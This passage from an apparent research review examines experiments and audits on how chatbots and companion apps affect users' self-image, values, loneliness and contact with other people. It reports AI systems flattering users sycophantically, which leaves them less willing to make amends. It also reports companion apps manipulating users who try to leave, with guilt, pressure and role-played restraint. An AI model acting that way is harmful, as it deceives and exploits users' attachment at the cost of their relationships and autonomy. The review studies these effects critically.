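The impersonal-topic group filled in the same questionnaire twice and talked to the same chatbot, so if practice or simply talking to a chatbot explained the result, these participants should have shifted as much as the others. They shifted 16 points, compared with 36 for the others. Li and colleagues conclude that the comparison rules out measurement noise, but it does so only for the 20-point difference between the groups, or about one point per trait. The other 16 points could still be noise.

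The comparison can't show that the AI's traits caused those 20 points. The personal topics included a proud accomplishment, a treasured memory and what the participant was most grateful for. Spending nine minutes on such topics with a friend or a notebook might also make people think better of themselves, but no group in the experiment did either. The researchers also acknowledge that they didn't vary the chatbot's personality. If people rated themselves gloomier and more reserved after talking to a gloomy, reserved chatbot, a general lift in mood couldn't explain it.

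Ana's companion tells her directly that she is brave. In this experiment, only 13 of 1,919 conversational turns mentioned any of the traits on the questionnaire, so direct compliments seldom caused the changes in people's ratings. Li and colleagues cite research by Hung and colleagues in which positive feedback from an AI improved people's view of themselves, which is closer to Ana's case. Some users also say that a companion has made them more confident, but we can't tell from their accounts what would have happened without it.

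### Who was in the right

A person's self-image includes what she thinks of her own conduct, and the evidence here is stronger. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models take the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault, choosing only posts where readers had blamed the writer. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. These models, which include GPT-4o, are no longer the latest, so the rate may have changed, but the experiments on people depend less on it.

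The three experiments had 2,405 participants in all. In the first two, participants imagined that they had written one of four Reddit posts whose readers had blamed the writer. They then read an AI-generated reply that either took their side or agreed with those readers. In the third, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. The sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do.

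| After sycophantic advice, compared with the other kind | First imagined conflict | Second imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

Repairing the relationship meant, for example, apologising or changing one's own behaviour. The effects were smallest in the real conflicts, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about them. Even there, sycophancy had a large effect for one conversation, raising participants' belief that they were right by about one point on a seven-point scale and lowering their willingness to make amends by half a point.

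Unlike Li and colleagues, these researchers varied the content of the advice, so we can be fairly confident that it caused the difference. But they compared sycophantic advice with more critical advice and had no group that received no advice. The same difference could therefore appear if the sycophantic chatbot left people as stubborn as before and the more critical one changed their minds. Either way, a user who gets the sycophantic chatbot misses a conversation that might have led her to go back to her sister.

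It is also unclear how many participants in the third experiment had been in the wrong. The researchers chose ambiguous kinds of conflict and heard only one side, so some of those who felt vindicated may have been in the right. They also measured only what people said they were willing to do, and nobody checked whether the participants apologised. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter in *Science* replying to the paper, therefore goes a little too far in describing the findings as a causal link between how developers align models and how people behave.

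The earlier version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), suggests how the effect might work. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view. This finding was exploratory, but it fits Leuenberger's worry about a companion that hears only one side. A companion can't know what Ana's sister thinks, but it can ask Ana how her sister might see the conflict.

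In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote some replies in a warm, human style and others in a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. So even if users want warmth, as an operator might say, it needn't come with flattery. A companion could be warm with Ana and still tell her that she had been unfair to her sister. This result may not hold for companions, though, because one friendly message from a stranger isn't much like a relationship that has lasted for months, and attachment might make flattery more persuasive.

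Seeing a companion as a loyal friend might also make it less persuasive. In the second experiment, sycophantic advice had more effect on people who thought its source was objective. If Ana thinks her companion always takes her side, she may discount what it says about the quarrel. Someone who asks ChatGPT the same question may think she is getting a neutral opinion.

### Values after a neutral conversation

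In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether a chatbot can change what people think is important even if, unlike a sycophantic chatbot, it doesn't take sides. Each of their 200 American participants wrote advice to a stranger about three dilemmas in turn. In one, the stranger had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying in a preferred city with a partner. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The chatbots had instructions to help people reason but never recommend anything, and no values were named in those instructions. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that set out the considerations.

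After each dilemma, participants read short descriptions of people with different values and rated from 1 to 6 how much each person was like them. The researchers averaged the ratings for personal values, such as achievement and independence, and subtracted the average for social values, such as tradition and care for others. For example, someone who averages 4.0 on personal values and 4.4 on social values scores –0.4. If her personal average rises to 4.3 after a chat and her social average stays the same, her score becomes –0.1, a shift of 0.3 towards personal values.

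Compared with people who had read the fixed text, those who had talked to a chatbot moved towards personal values by 0.43 with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini (effect sizes of 0.37 to 0.51). They mostly gave more weight to their own success and standing, and didn't report caring much less about others. By the end of the third dilemma, which they handled without a chatbot, the difference had disappeared.

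An effect that vanishes so quickly can still do harm, because people often talk to a chatbot when they have something to decide. If Ana asks her companion late one evening whether she should move away for a job, she might accept the offer before going to bed, when her values won't return to normal until morning.

Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models passed on a leaning towards individual ambition that earlier research has found in their output. All three models moved people in the same direction, which fits this explanation, but it would also fit if discussing a stranger's career for a few minutes simply made people think more about careers. Neither they nor Li and colleagues varied the chatbot's character, so we can't tell which explanation is right. The chats also took about four minutes longer than reading the text did, and the extra thinking may have mattered more than the conversation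 partner. Participants were discussing other people's problems, and the effect might be stronger for their own decisions, or weaker because they would have thought about them for longer.

### The appeal of agreement

Leuenberger's adjustable agreeableness would help only if some users chose a setting below the most agreeable. In all three of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people preferred the sycophantic advice. They rated it as better, trusted its source more and were more willing to use that source again, though the advice made them less willing to repair their relationships.

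*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) found a similar preference when the subject was public policy. In the experiment, 1,000 people in Britain spent three to five minutes discussing a topic, such as higher taxes for the rich, with a version of GPT-5 that the researchers had told which side to take and whether to behave like an extrovert or an introvert. People who already leaned towards the model's side rated it as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive. The correlations were modest, between about 0.14 and 0.29, so agreement explains at most about 8% of the variation in each rating.

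Sharing a personality with the model increased users' liking for it much less than sharing opinions did. Introverts liked the introverted model less than extroverts did, possibly because neither the user nor the model kept the conversation going. If companions work the same way, an operator that wants users to like its chatbot would gain more by matching their opinions than their temperament. A chatbot designed to do this would be less likely to tell users when they are wrong.

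Yet people changed their opinions more after talking to a model that disagreed with them. Regression to the mean could explain part of this, because people whose first answers were unusually critical would probably drift back towards the middle anyway, and if the model took the other side, this drift would look like persuasion. But the researchers assigned the model's side at random, and people still moved towards it by an average of 0.2 on a five-point scale, which regression to the mean can't explain. So people do listen to a chatbot that argues with them, but they like it less, and an operator that relies on their ratings will tend to drop it.

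### Whether people notice

Users could allow for a chatbot's influence if they could tell when it was happening, but these experiments suggest that they often can't. At the end of Li and colleagues' experiment, 33 of the 46 people who had discussed personal topics said they hadn't noticed any change in how they saw themselves, while the other 13 said they had. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because few people would notice a shift of two points on a slider, and the 13 may have noticed something other than a shift towards the AI.

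The other experiments had similar results. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, how much people liked or trusted the chatbot didn't significantly predict whose values would shift. In Eder and colleagues' experiment, people found the models that agreed with them more persuasive, but the models that disagreed changed more minds. Telling people that an AI had written the advice didn't protect them either. In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, the advice affected them about as much as it affected participants who were told that a person had written it.

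This affects what Ana could consent to. A notice that her companion is an AI probably won't make its flattery less effective. Li and colleagues suggest a more informative notice, telling users that the chatbot tends to be optimistic and supportive and that this may affect how they see things. That describes the influence, but these experiments didn't test whether such a notice works. When the operator asks Ana to renew her consent, it should also show her how her self-ratings have changed, since she may not have noticed.

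Li and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that anyone manipulated the participants, at least on accounts that require intention, because GPT-4o was using its ordinary manner and nobody had chosen it to change how people saw themselves. It would be different if an operator gave its companion an anxious or submissive personality in the hope that users would become more like it. Li and colleagues warn that companies could do this to make customers more loyal. Whether it would work is unknown. Eder and colleagues varied how extroverted the model was, but they measured the extroversion of their 1,000 participants only before the chat. Measuring it again afterwards would have tested whether users became more like the model.

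### How long the effects last

Only Rahman and colleagues tested for their effect again after a further task, and by then it had disappeared. None of the experiments used a companion app.

| Experiment | What changed | When the researchers measured it | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Self-ratings moved closer to the AI's | Straight after one chat | GPT-4o |
| Cheng and colleagues | People felt more in the right and less willing to make amends | Straight after one reply or one chat | Models made sycophantic or not |
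| Rahman and colleagues | Personal values gained weight | Straight after one chat, and again after the next task | ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini |
| Eder and colleagues | Opinions moved towards the model's side | Straight after one chat | GPT-5 |

Some effects of talking to a chatbot last longer. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which a five-minute chat changed people's moral judgements for two weeks. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to change them, and neutral chats had no effect. Persuasion on a specific point may last longer than a general shift in outlook, because people can remember an argument and repeat it to themselves. If so, a companion that argues to Ana every week that her sister is selfish is more worrying than one whose cheerfulness makes Ana more cheerful.

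A companion's influence depends heavily on whether small effects add up. In Li and colleagues' experiment, one chat about personal topics closed about 8.5% of the distance between the user's self-image and the AI's. If that shift lasted in full and each further chat closed 8.5% of the remaining distance, only 0.915³⁰, or 7%, of the original distance would be left after 30 evenings, and Ana would have nearly the same picture of herself as her chatbot has of itself. This is hard to believe, because plenty of people have confided in ChatGPT every day for much longer than a month and still see themselves in very different ways. Most of the shift must fade, or later chats must do less than the first. But if the shift fades completely by the next evening, 30 chats do no more than one. The example of Ana's ten evenings assumed that the small changes to her preferences each evening would last, which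 these experiments haven't shown.

Li and colleagues think the shift could accumulate, because studies of conversations between people have found that changes in self-image can carry over to later occasions. This could happen through what people do before the effect fades. Suppose the companion's encouragement makes Ana feel braver only until the following afternoon. If she speaks up in a meeting that morning, she will have a new reason to think she is brave that won't fade overnight. But if everyone ignores her, she may end up less confident than before. To find out which is more common, researchers would have to follow people who use a real companion for months, and ask them about experiences like Ana's meeting as well as their traits.

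## Experiments on loneliness and contact with other people

A companion might change how lonely Ana feels, how much she sees of other people, or both. Loneliness is the feeling of having less company than one wants, so a companion could relieve it while Ana sees less of her sister. That would be displacement, the loss of time or contact with people because a chatbot takes their place. To test for it, researchers have to measure contact as well as loneliness.

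Several trials have run for weeks, if not months. They assign people to groups at random, so the groups should be alike in everything except the treatment. The conclusions a trial can support still depend on what the comparison group does, since a chatbot may look good compared with sitting alone in silence but poor compared with contact with a fellow student.

### Relief after one conversation

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports the most favourable results. In one of its experiments, people spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot named Jessie, talking to another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Those who talked to the chatbot were about a fifth less lonely afterwards, an effect size of 0.25. Those who talked to a person improved by almost the same amount (0.24), and those who did nothing felt slightly lonelier. The chatbot also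 relieved loneliness more than people had expected. Jessie ran on a version of GPT-3, which is very weak by today's standards.

The researchers recruited 601 people and excluded 305, mostly for misreading a question about the survey, though including them didn't change the results. They analysed 54 people who had talked to the chatbot and 46 who had talked to a person, which is too few to show that the two work equally well. The evidence that the chatbot worked better than YouTube is also weak. Loneliness fell by 6.8 points after the chatbot, which was statistically significant, and by 3.1 points after YouTube, which wasn't. But judging by the published averages, chance alone would produce a gap that large between the two falls about one time in eight. The evidence that the chatbot worked better than doing nothing is much stronger.

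In a second experiment, people talked to a chatbot every day for a week. According to a later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), these conversations relieved loneliness throughout the week, but the relief didn't build up from one day to the next. If Ana's companion works like this, she feels better every evening and is as lonely as before by the following afternoon. This relief has some value, but it also gives her a reason to come back every night.

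### Three weeks with Replika and two with Sam

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults either to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. They checked screenshots to make sure participants did so. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness or on a social health scale, which covers belonging and satisfaction with one's social life.

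Replika users reported a stronger desire for company on days 7 and 14, at about 1.9 on a five-point scale compared with 1.5 for the other group. The difference had disappeared by day 21. The questions asked whether people wanted or needed company, support or someone to talk to right now, so it is hard to tell whether the higher scores were a good sign. They could mean that Replika had made people more eager to see their friends, or that it had left people missing them.

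With about 78 people in each group, a trial has a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.45 standard deviations and will usually miss one of 0.2. So Replika may have had a modest effect, good or bad, that this trial couldn't detect. The researchers also asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive. This was a sensible precaution, but it limited how much participants could confide in Replika, which is much of the point of having a companion.

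Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with family and friends (a correlation of 0.71 by day 21), but they didn't score significantly higher on social health. People may believe that a companion is improving their social lives even when their answers to a questionnaire about their social lives show no improvement.

*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Ruo-Ning Li, 2025) describes a trial at the University of British Columbia in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a random fellow student, texting a chatbot named Sam or writing a brief journal entry each day. (This is a different Li from the one who studied self-image.) Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other two groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random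 Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

The researchers had told the chatbot, Sam, to validate students' feelings and show that it cared, and its messages contained more empathy than the human partners' did. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that students also felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal. This fits the earlier experiments, in which a chatbot brought quick relief that didn't build up over time.

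Ruo-Ning Li suspects that Sam's users missed the chance to look after somebody else. They showed much less empathy towards Sam than the other students showed towards their partners. De Freitas worries about the opposite case, in which a companion seems distressed and its user gives it care that she might have given to people. Both could be right, since Sam's instructions were to give support, not ask for it. An operator that made its companion needier might make users feel more useful, but would also make it harder for them to leave.

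The human partners had some advantages unrelated to conversation. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reports that the pairs had met briefly in the laboratory, and that a third of the students in that group exchanged contact details at the end. A fellow student can also invite you to a party. De Freitas adds that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. The trial is therefore good evidence that meeting another student helps new students more than a chatbot does, but weaker evidence that the same conversation would help more if a human typed it. The trial also doesn't show that Sam made anyone lonelier.

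### Making a chatbot warmer or colder

Hannah Rose Kirk, who also led the work on socioaffective alignment, ran a much larger trial with colleagues. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) compared versions of one chatbot with each other, rather than a chatbot with no chatbot. The versions differed in how strongly they encouraged a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming feelings and showing personal interest.

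The researchers made these versions by altering the model's internal workings. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained another list, *v*, so that adding it to the model's numbers *h* makes the replies more like those of someone seeking a friend, and subtracting it makes them colder. The altered numbers are *h* + *λv*, where *λ* sets the strength and took five values from –1 to +1. Unlike a written instruction, this change is very hard for a user to talk the model out of.

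For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday. Half discussed personal and emotional topics and half discussed politics. In the first session, people found the warm versions (those with a positive *λ*) more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But over the whole month, people with a warm version felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and at the end they were 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

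This attachment had no detectable benefit for participants. Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval –0.05 to 0.05). They changed social health, a combined measure of loneliness and contact with friends and family, by 0.04 (–0.02 to 0.10). These results are much more informative than those of the Replika trial, which also found no difference, because the narrow intervals make an average effect larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation unlikely in either direction.

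Kirk and colleagues also looked for signs of dependence, which they counted as present if, over the month, a participant became sadder about conversations ending but came to like the chatbot less. They found this pattern in 23% of participants. There was one more such case for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, an increase of about four percentage points. Among people who had a warm version and also discussed their emotions, the combination closest to using a companion, there was one more case for every 11 people than among those who had a cold version and didn't discuss their emotions.

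This pattern is an early warning of emotional dependence rather than a diagnosis. Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot to a degree that harms the user or is hard to stop, and Kirk and colleagues measured only whether two sets of ratings were rising or falling. Sadness rose mostly in the last week, when all participants were about to lose the chatbot. Someone who was slightly bored with it and slightly sorry that the study was over could have counted as showing the warning sign.

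Attachment was strongest at a *λ* of 0.5, and people found the warmest version somewhat off-putting. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as their chatbot at 0.28. An operator that wanted attached users would therefore not need to make its companion as warm as possible, and could find the most effective setting by testing. Letting the chatbot draw on earlier conversations had little effect on most of what they measured.

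Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), some of whom worked at OpenAI, also varied the chatbot in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants used text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and were given personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. People who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely than those who used text, and people given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those given a free choice. The estimated differences were 0.03 or 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Voice users were also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, by 0.07 points with the neutral voice and 0.11 with the expressive one, on a scale from 1 to 5.

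Even these small differences are uncertain, because Fang and colleagues adjusted for how long people talked. That time was partly a result of the treatment, since voice users talked for longer, and adjusting for such a result can distort the comparison.

Fang and colleagues' best-known finding is that people who talked to ChatGPT for longer were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and were more dependent on the chatbot. But participants chose how long to talk, so this part of the study wasn't an experiment. The researchers took account of how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose boyfriend left her in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more because of the breakup. Across the whole sample, loneliness and contact with people both fell slightly over the four weeks. Every group used the chatbot, so nobody can tell whether ChatGPT contributed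 to either change.

### When friends compare badly with a flatterer

A chatbot could make a user's social life less enjoyable without changing it in any other way. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times in three weeks.

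People who used the sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral one, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 (an effect size of 0.20). They didn't spend significantly less time with others, but they came closer to preferring the chatbot to friends and family for personal advice, by 0.37 points on another seven-point scale.

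Ibrahim and colleagues think the sycophantic chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. In the neutral group, participants felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points, though participants didn't feel significantly less understood by people than the neutral group did.

The example of Ana's ten evenings assumed that a companion would lower the value she puts on an evening with people from 5 to 3. Satisfaction fell far less in this trial, by 0.19 points after 12 conversations, and it was only an exploratory measure. The researchers had also chosen topics on which flattery could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. But if Ana finds dinner with her sister a little less satisfying each month, she may in time arrange fewer dinners, and three weeks is too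 short to tell whether that would happen.

Letting users adjust how agreeable a chatbot is, as Leuenberger suggests, may not help. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels, and 55% wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. These people tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

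### Two weeks without AI

All these trials gave people a chatbot. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that instead took AI assistants away from 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers assigned 306 of them to go without AI assistants for two weeks and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

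These people were not companion users. More than four in five said they used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations. A fifth had never used AI for social purposes.

Compared with the one-day group, people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move someone of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. They also reported meeting people in person more often (0.18) and having more social support (0.10). In daily surveys, they reported interacting with more people, and the gap between the groups widened over the two weeks. The average difference in time spent socialising could have been due to chance, but it also grew. Their working hours, emotional state and general well-being didn't change significantly.

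Participants' written answers suggest how this happened. Some asked a relative for a recipe or discussed an idea with a colleague when they would normally have asked ChatGPT. About 8% of the answers mentioned turning to people in this way, and 9% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions. In 42%, participants reported little or no change in their social lives. So an assistant can displace human contact even when nobody uses it as a friend, because asking for help is one of the ways people keep in touch.

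Two weeks after the trial, 442 people answered a follow-up survey (the paper's section on dropouts gives 433). Those who had given up AI during the trial were still less lonely than the others, now by 0.16 standard deviations. Oddly, the effect was larger once people could use AI again. The abstainers may have kept up the contacts they had made. They also said they were using AI less than the others, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference.

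Uneven dropout is another possible explanation. In the two-week group, 86% of people completed the trial's final survey, compared with 74% in the one-day group, perhaps because the first group could earn an $80 bonus for abstaining and the second less than $6. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, giving up AI would look more helpful than it was. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the two-week results to account for dropout and got similar estimates, but reweighting corrects only for differences they had measured. They also departed from their preregistered statistical model. Finally, participants knew they were giving up AI, so some may have reported the benefits they thought the researchers were looking for.

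People who had been using ChatGPT for longer benefited more from stopping, but how many minutes they used it each day made no difference. If the same is true of companions, someone who has chatted briefly every night for three years may have lost more contact with other people than someone who has chatted for hours every night since last month.

We can't assume that this result applies to companion users, because someone who gives up Replika loses a confidant rather than a practical tool. She might call her friends, or she might have none and be miserable for two weeks. Running the same trial with companion users would be the most direct test of whether companion chatbots displace contact with people, though the researchers would need a plan for participants who took the loss badly.

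### Why the results differ

| Trial | People and length | What it compared | Loneliness and satisfaction | Contact with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 296, 15 minutes | Chatbot, person, YouTube or nothing | Less lonely after the chatbot (0.25) | Not measured |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 155, three weeks | Replika or word games | No significant difference | No significant difference in social health |
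| Ruo-Ning Li | 296, two weeks | Student, chatbot or journal | Loneliness down 9% with a student and 2% with the others | A third in the student group exchanged details |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028, four weeks | Warmer or colder chatbot | No detectable difference in social health | Included in social health |
| Fang and colleagues | 981, four weeks | Voice or text, and topics | Slightly less lonely with voice | No clear difference between voice and text |
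| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364, three weeks | Sycophantic or neutral chatbot | Less satisfied with company (0.20) | No significant difference in time |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625, two weeks | Two weeks or one day without AI | Less lonely without AI (0.10) | More meetings in person (0.18) |

Much of the disagreement comes from when the researchers measured loneliness and what they compared the chatbot with. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt straight after a chat, and their clearest comparison was with 15 minutes of doing nothing, which made people lonelier. Ruo-Ning Li asked after two weeks and compared the chatbot with a potential friend. Both findings can be true, because a chatbot can easily help more than doing nothing but less than a new friend.

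Zhao and colleagues' finding that removing AI increases contact with other people is harder to reconcile with the other results, because it suggests that adding AI should reduce contact. But trials that add a chatbot add only a few minutes to any AI use people already have. A third of Kirk and colleagues' participants had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the year before the trial began, mostly through assistants such as ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues instead removed an existing habit, which could have been displacing other activities for months or years.

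The participants also differ from an operator's actual customers. Apart from Ruo-Ning Li's students, most joined through websites that pay people to take part in research. Someone who downloads Replika after a divorce has little in common with someone paid to chat with it for ten minutes, and might gain more from a companion or come to depend on it more heavily.

Finally, almost all these results depend on what people say about themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues' trial shows why this is a problem, since a chatbot that raises someone's standards can lower her rating of her social life even when it hasn't changed. Companions may also do harm that loneliness ratings don't capture. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out that someone who sees less of other people may slowly get worse at connecting with them without feeling lonely in the meantime.

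One trial provides some experimental support for the idea that assistants displace contact with other people, though the effect was small. The same effect is plausible for companions, but the Replika trial was too small to test for it. Surveys of companion users, such as *Living with AI Companions* (2026), link heavier use to less human contact, but this may be because lonely people use companions more.

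### What an average hides about isolated people

Suppose 80% of the people in a trial have plenty of friends, and a chatbot worsens their social health by 0.05 standard deviations. The other 20% have nobody, and the chatbot improves their social health by 0.20 standard deviations. The average effect is 0.8 × (–0.05) + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0. The researchers would correctly report no average effect, though the chatbot had affected everyone. If the signs were reversed, the average would still be zero, but the chatbot would be harming the people with the fewest alternatives.

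Researchers can check whether a chatbot affects isolated people differently by comparing groups within a trial. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the sycophantic chatbot's effects on their main outcomes were no stronger among people with weaker social ties, but those outcomes didn't include satisfaction with company. Such comparisons also need far more people. If a fifth of the participants are isolated, the estimate of how differently the chatbot affects them is 2.5 times as uncertain as the estimate of its overall effect. A trial would need about six times as many people to measure that difference as precisely.

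Most of the students in Ruo-Ning Li's trial weren't very lonely when it began, and they lived among thousands of possible friends. Elizabeth Dunn, the trial's senior researcher, told UBC that companion chatbots might be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults. Someone who is old and housebound doesn't have a fellow student to text with every day.

### Encouragement to see other people

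In the sister case, the companion uses its influence to send Ana to someone else. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that comes closest to testing this. The trial studied Flourish, a well-being app whose chatbot, Sunnie, talks with users about their feelings and then suggests an activity. Some activities are solitary, such as keeping a journal, and others involve people, such as complimenting someone or having a meaningful conversation. The app's designers say they want it to encourage connections with people and not only with AI.

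For six weeks, 486 students at three American colleges either had the app or were on a waiting list for it. Loneliness fell in both groups, but slightly faster among those with the app (a standardised coefficient of –0.03). Their sense of belonging also rose a little more. Depression, anxiety and stress didn't change significantly.

Cachia and colleagues suspect that the suggestions to connect with people helped, but their trial can't show that. Their app, Flourish, did several things at once, and the comparison group got nothing, so keeping a journal or the feeling of taking part might explain the results. They don't report whether students saw more people. They tested about a dozen outcomes, and the six significant ones had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. None would remain significant after a strict correction for that many tests. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish,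 and a third, De Freitas, advises the company and owns shares in it.

*Remini* (2025) tested a chatbot that guides pairs of loved ones through shared memories. In a study of 48 people, it strengthened their bond more than a simpler chatbot did, but they had already agreed to talk to each other. Ruo-Ning Li's trial suggests that contact helps once it happens, since two weeks of texting a stranger reduced loneliness by 9%, but a researcher had introduced them. None of these trials shows whether someone will ring her sister because a chatbot urges her to.

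A trial could test whether a companion's reminders lead users to contact other people. It would recruit people who already use a companion and have named someone they would like to see more of, and assign them at random to four groups. In the first, the companion would mention other people only if the user did. In the second, it would also remind users of what they had said about the person, as in "You told me in March that you miss her." In the third, it would give the same reminder and add that it would be proud of the user for getting in touch. The fourth group would have the first group's companion and an ordinary calendar reminder, to check whether any reminder works as well as one from a companion. Comparing the second and third groups would show how many extra phone calls, if any, result from the companion's dishonest claim that it would feel proud.

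A trial of whether a companion chatbot's encouragement leads users to spend more time with other people should not rely on users' memories. Researchers should count calls and meetings from phone records that users agree to share, and also ask a relative, such as a sister. They should run the trial for six months, then switch off the encouragement for three more to see whether the contact lasts. They should also record calls that went badly, because an average increase in contact could hide a few users who went back to violent families because of the companion.

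Such a trial would need about 1,570 people in each group, or nearly 6,300 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10, the size Zhao and colleagues found for loneliness. Detecting an effect of 0.20 among isolated users alone would take about 390 of them in each group. A university would struggle to find that many companion users, but a large operator could easily. The operator would also learn whether encouraged users were more or less likely to renew their subscriptions, and so whether it could afford to keep encouraging them.

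## What audits and conversation records show companions doing

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided how the chatbot would behave. To learn how commercial companions treat their customers, researchers have posed as users or read real users' conversations. Either way, they see what a companion said but not why, and they seldom learn what the user did next.

### Goodbyes to six apps

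*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, the audit behind the goodnight case, examines what happens when a user tries to leave. De Freitas and two colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In records from three sources, 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations contained a goodbye, and the share could exceed half among the longest conversations, so an operator can often tell when a user is about to leave.

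The researchers then tested PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish, the well-being app. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion and then sending a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers ran this test 200 times on each app, with a new account or a fresh conversation each time, and two of them classified the replies using six categories of manipulative tactics.

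| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
| Restraint | The companion grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going." | 13% |
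| Ignoring the goodbye | The companion carries on as if the user had said nothing | 3% |

(The shares add up to 107%, so some replies must have used more than one tactic.)

PolyBuzz's companions used at least one tactic in 59% of their replies, Talkie's in 57%, Replika's in 31%, Character.AI's in 26.5%, Chai's in 13.5% and Flourish's in none. Without Flourish, the average is 37.4%. An early abstract gave 43%, and the latest version's closing discussion still says nearly half, but the counts for each app support the lower figure. De Freitas said in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that the number was much larger than his team had expected.

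The most common tactic, premature exit, is also the mildest. Many human friends say "You're leaving already?" and mean it kindly. Even excluding these replies, the five apps manipulated about a quarter of the users who said goodbye.

The abstract describes the goodbyes as real, but a language model wrote the conversations before them. The goodbyes came after only four exchanges, so the audit can't show how a companion behaves towards someone it has talked to for a year. By then it might plead more, or it might have learned that this user hates pleading.

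It is also hard to say who was responsible. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random from those on the screen. Users write many of these characters, and someone who writes a jealous boyfriend presumably wants him to object when she leaves, though the operator still decides which characters to display. User authorship is a weaker excuse for Replika, whose operator designs each user's companion, and nearly a third of Replika's replies were manipulative. The researchers don't know whether the tactics came from training, developers' instructions or something nobody planned.

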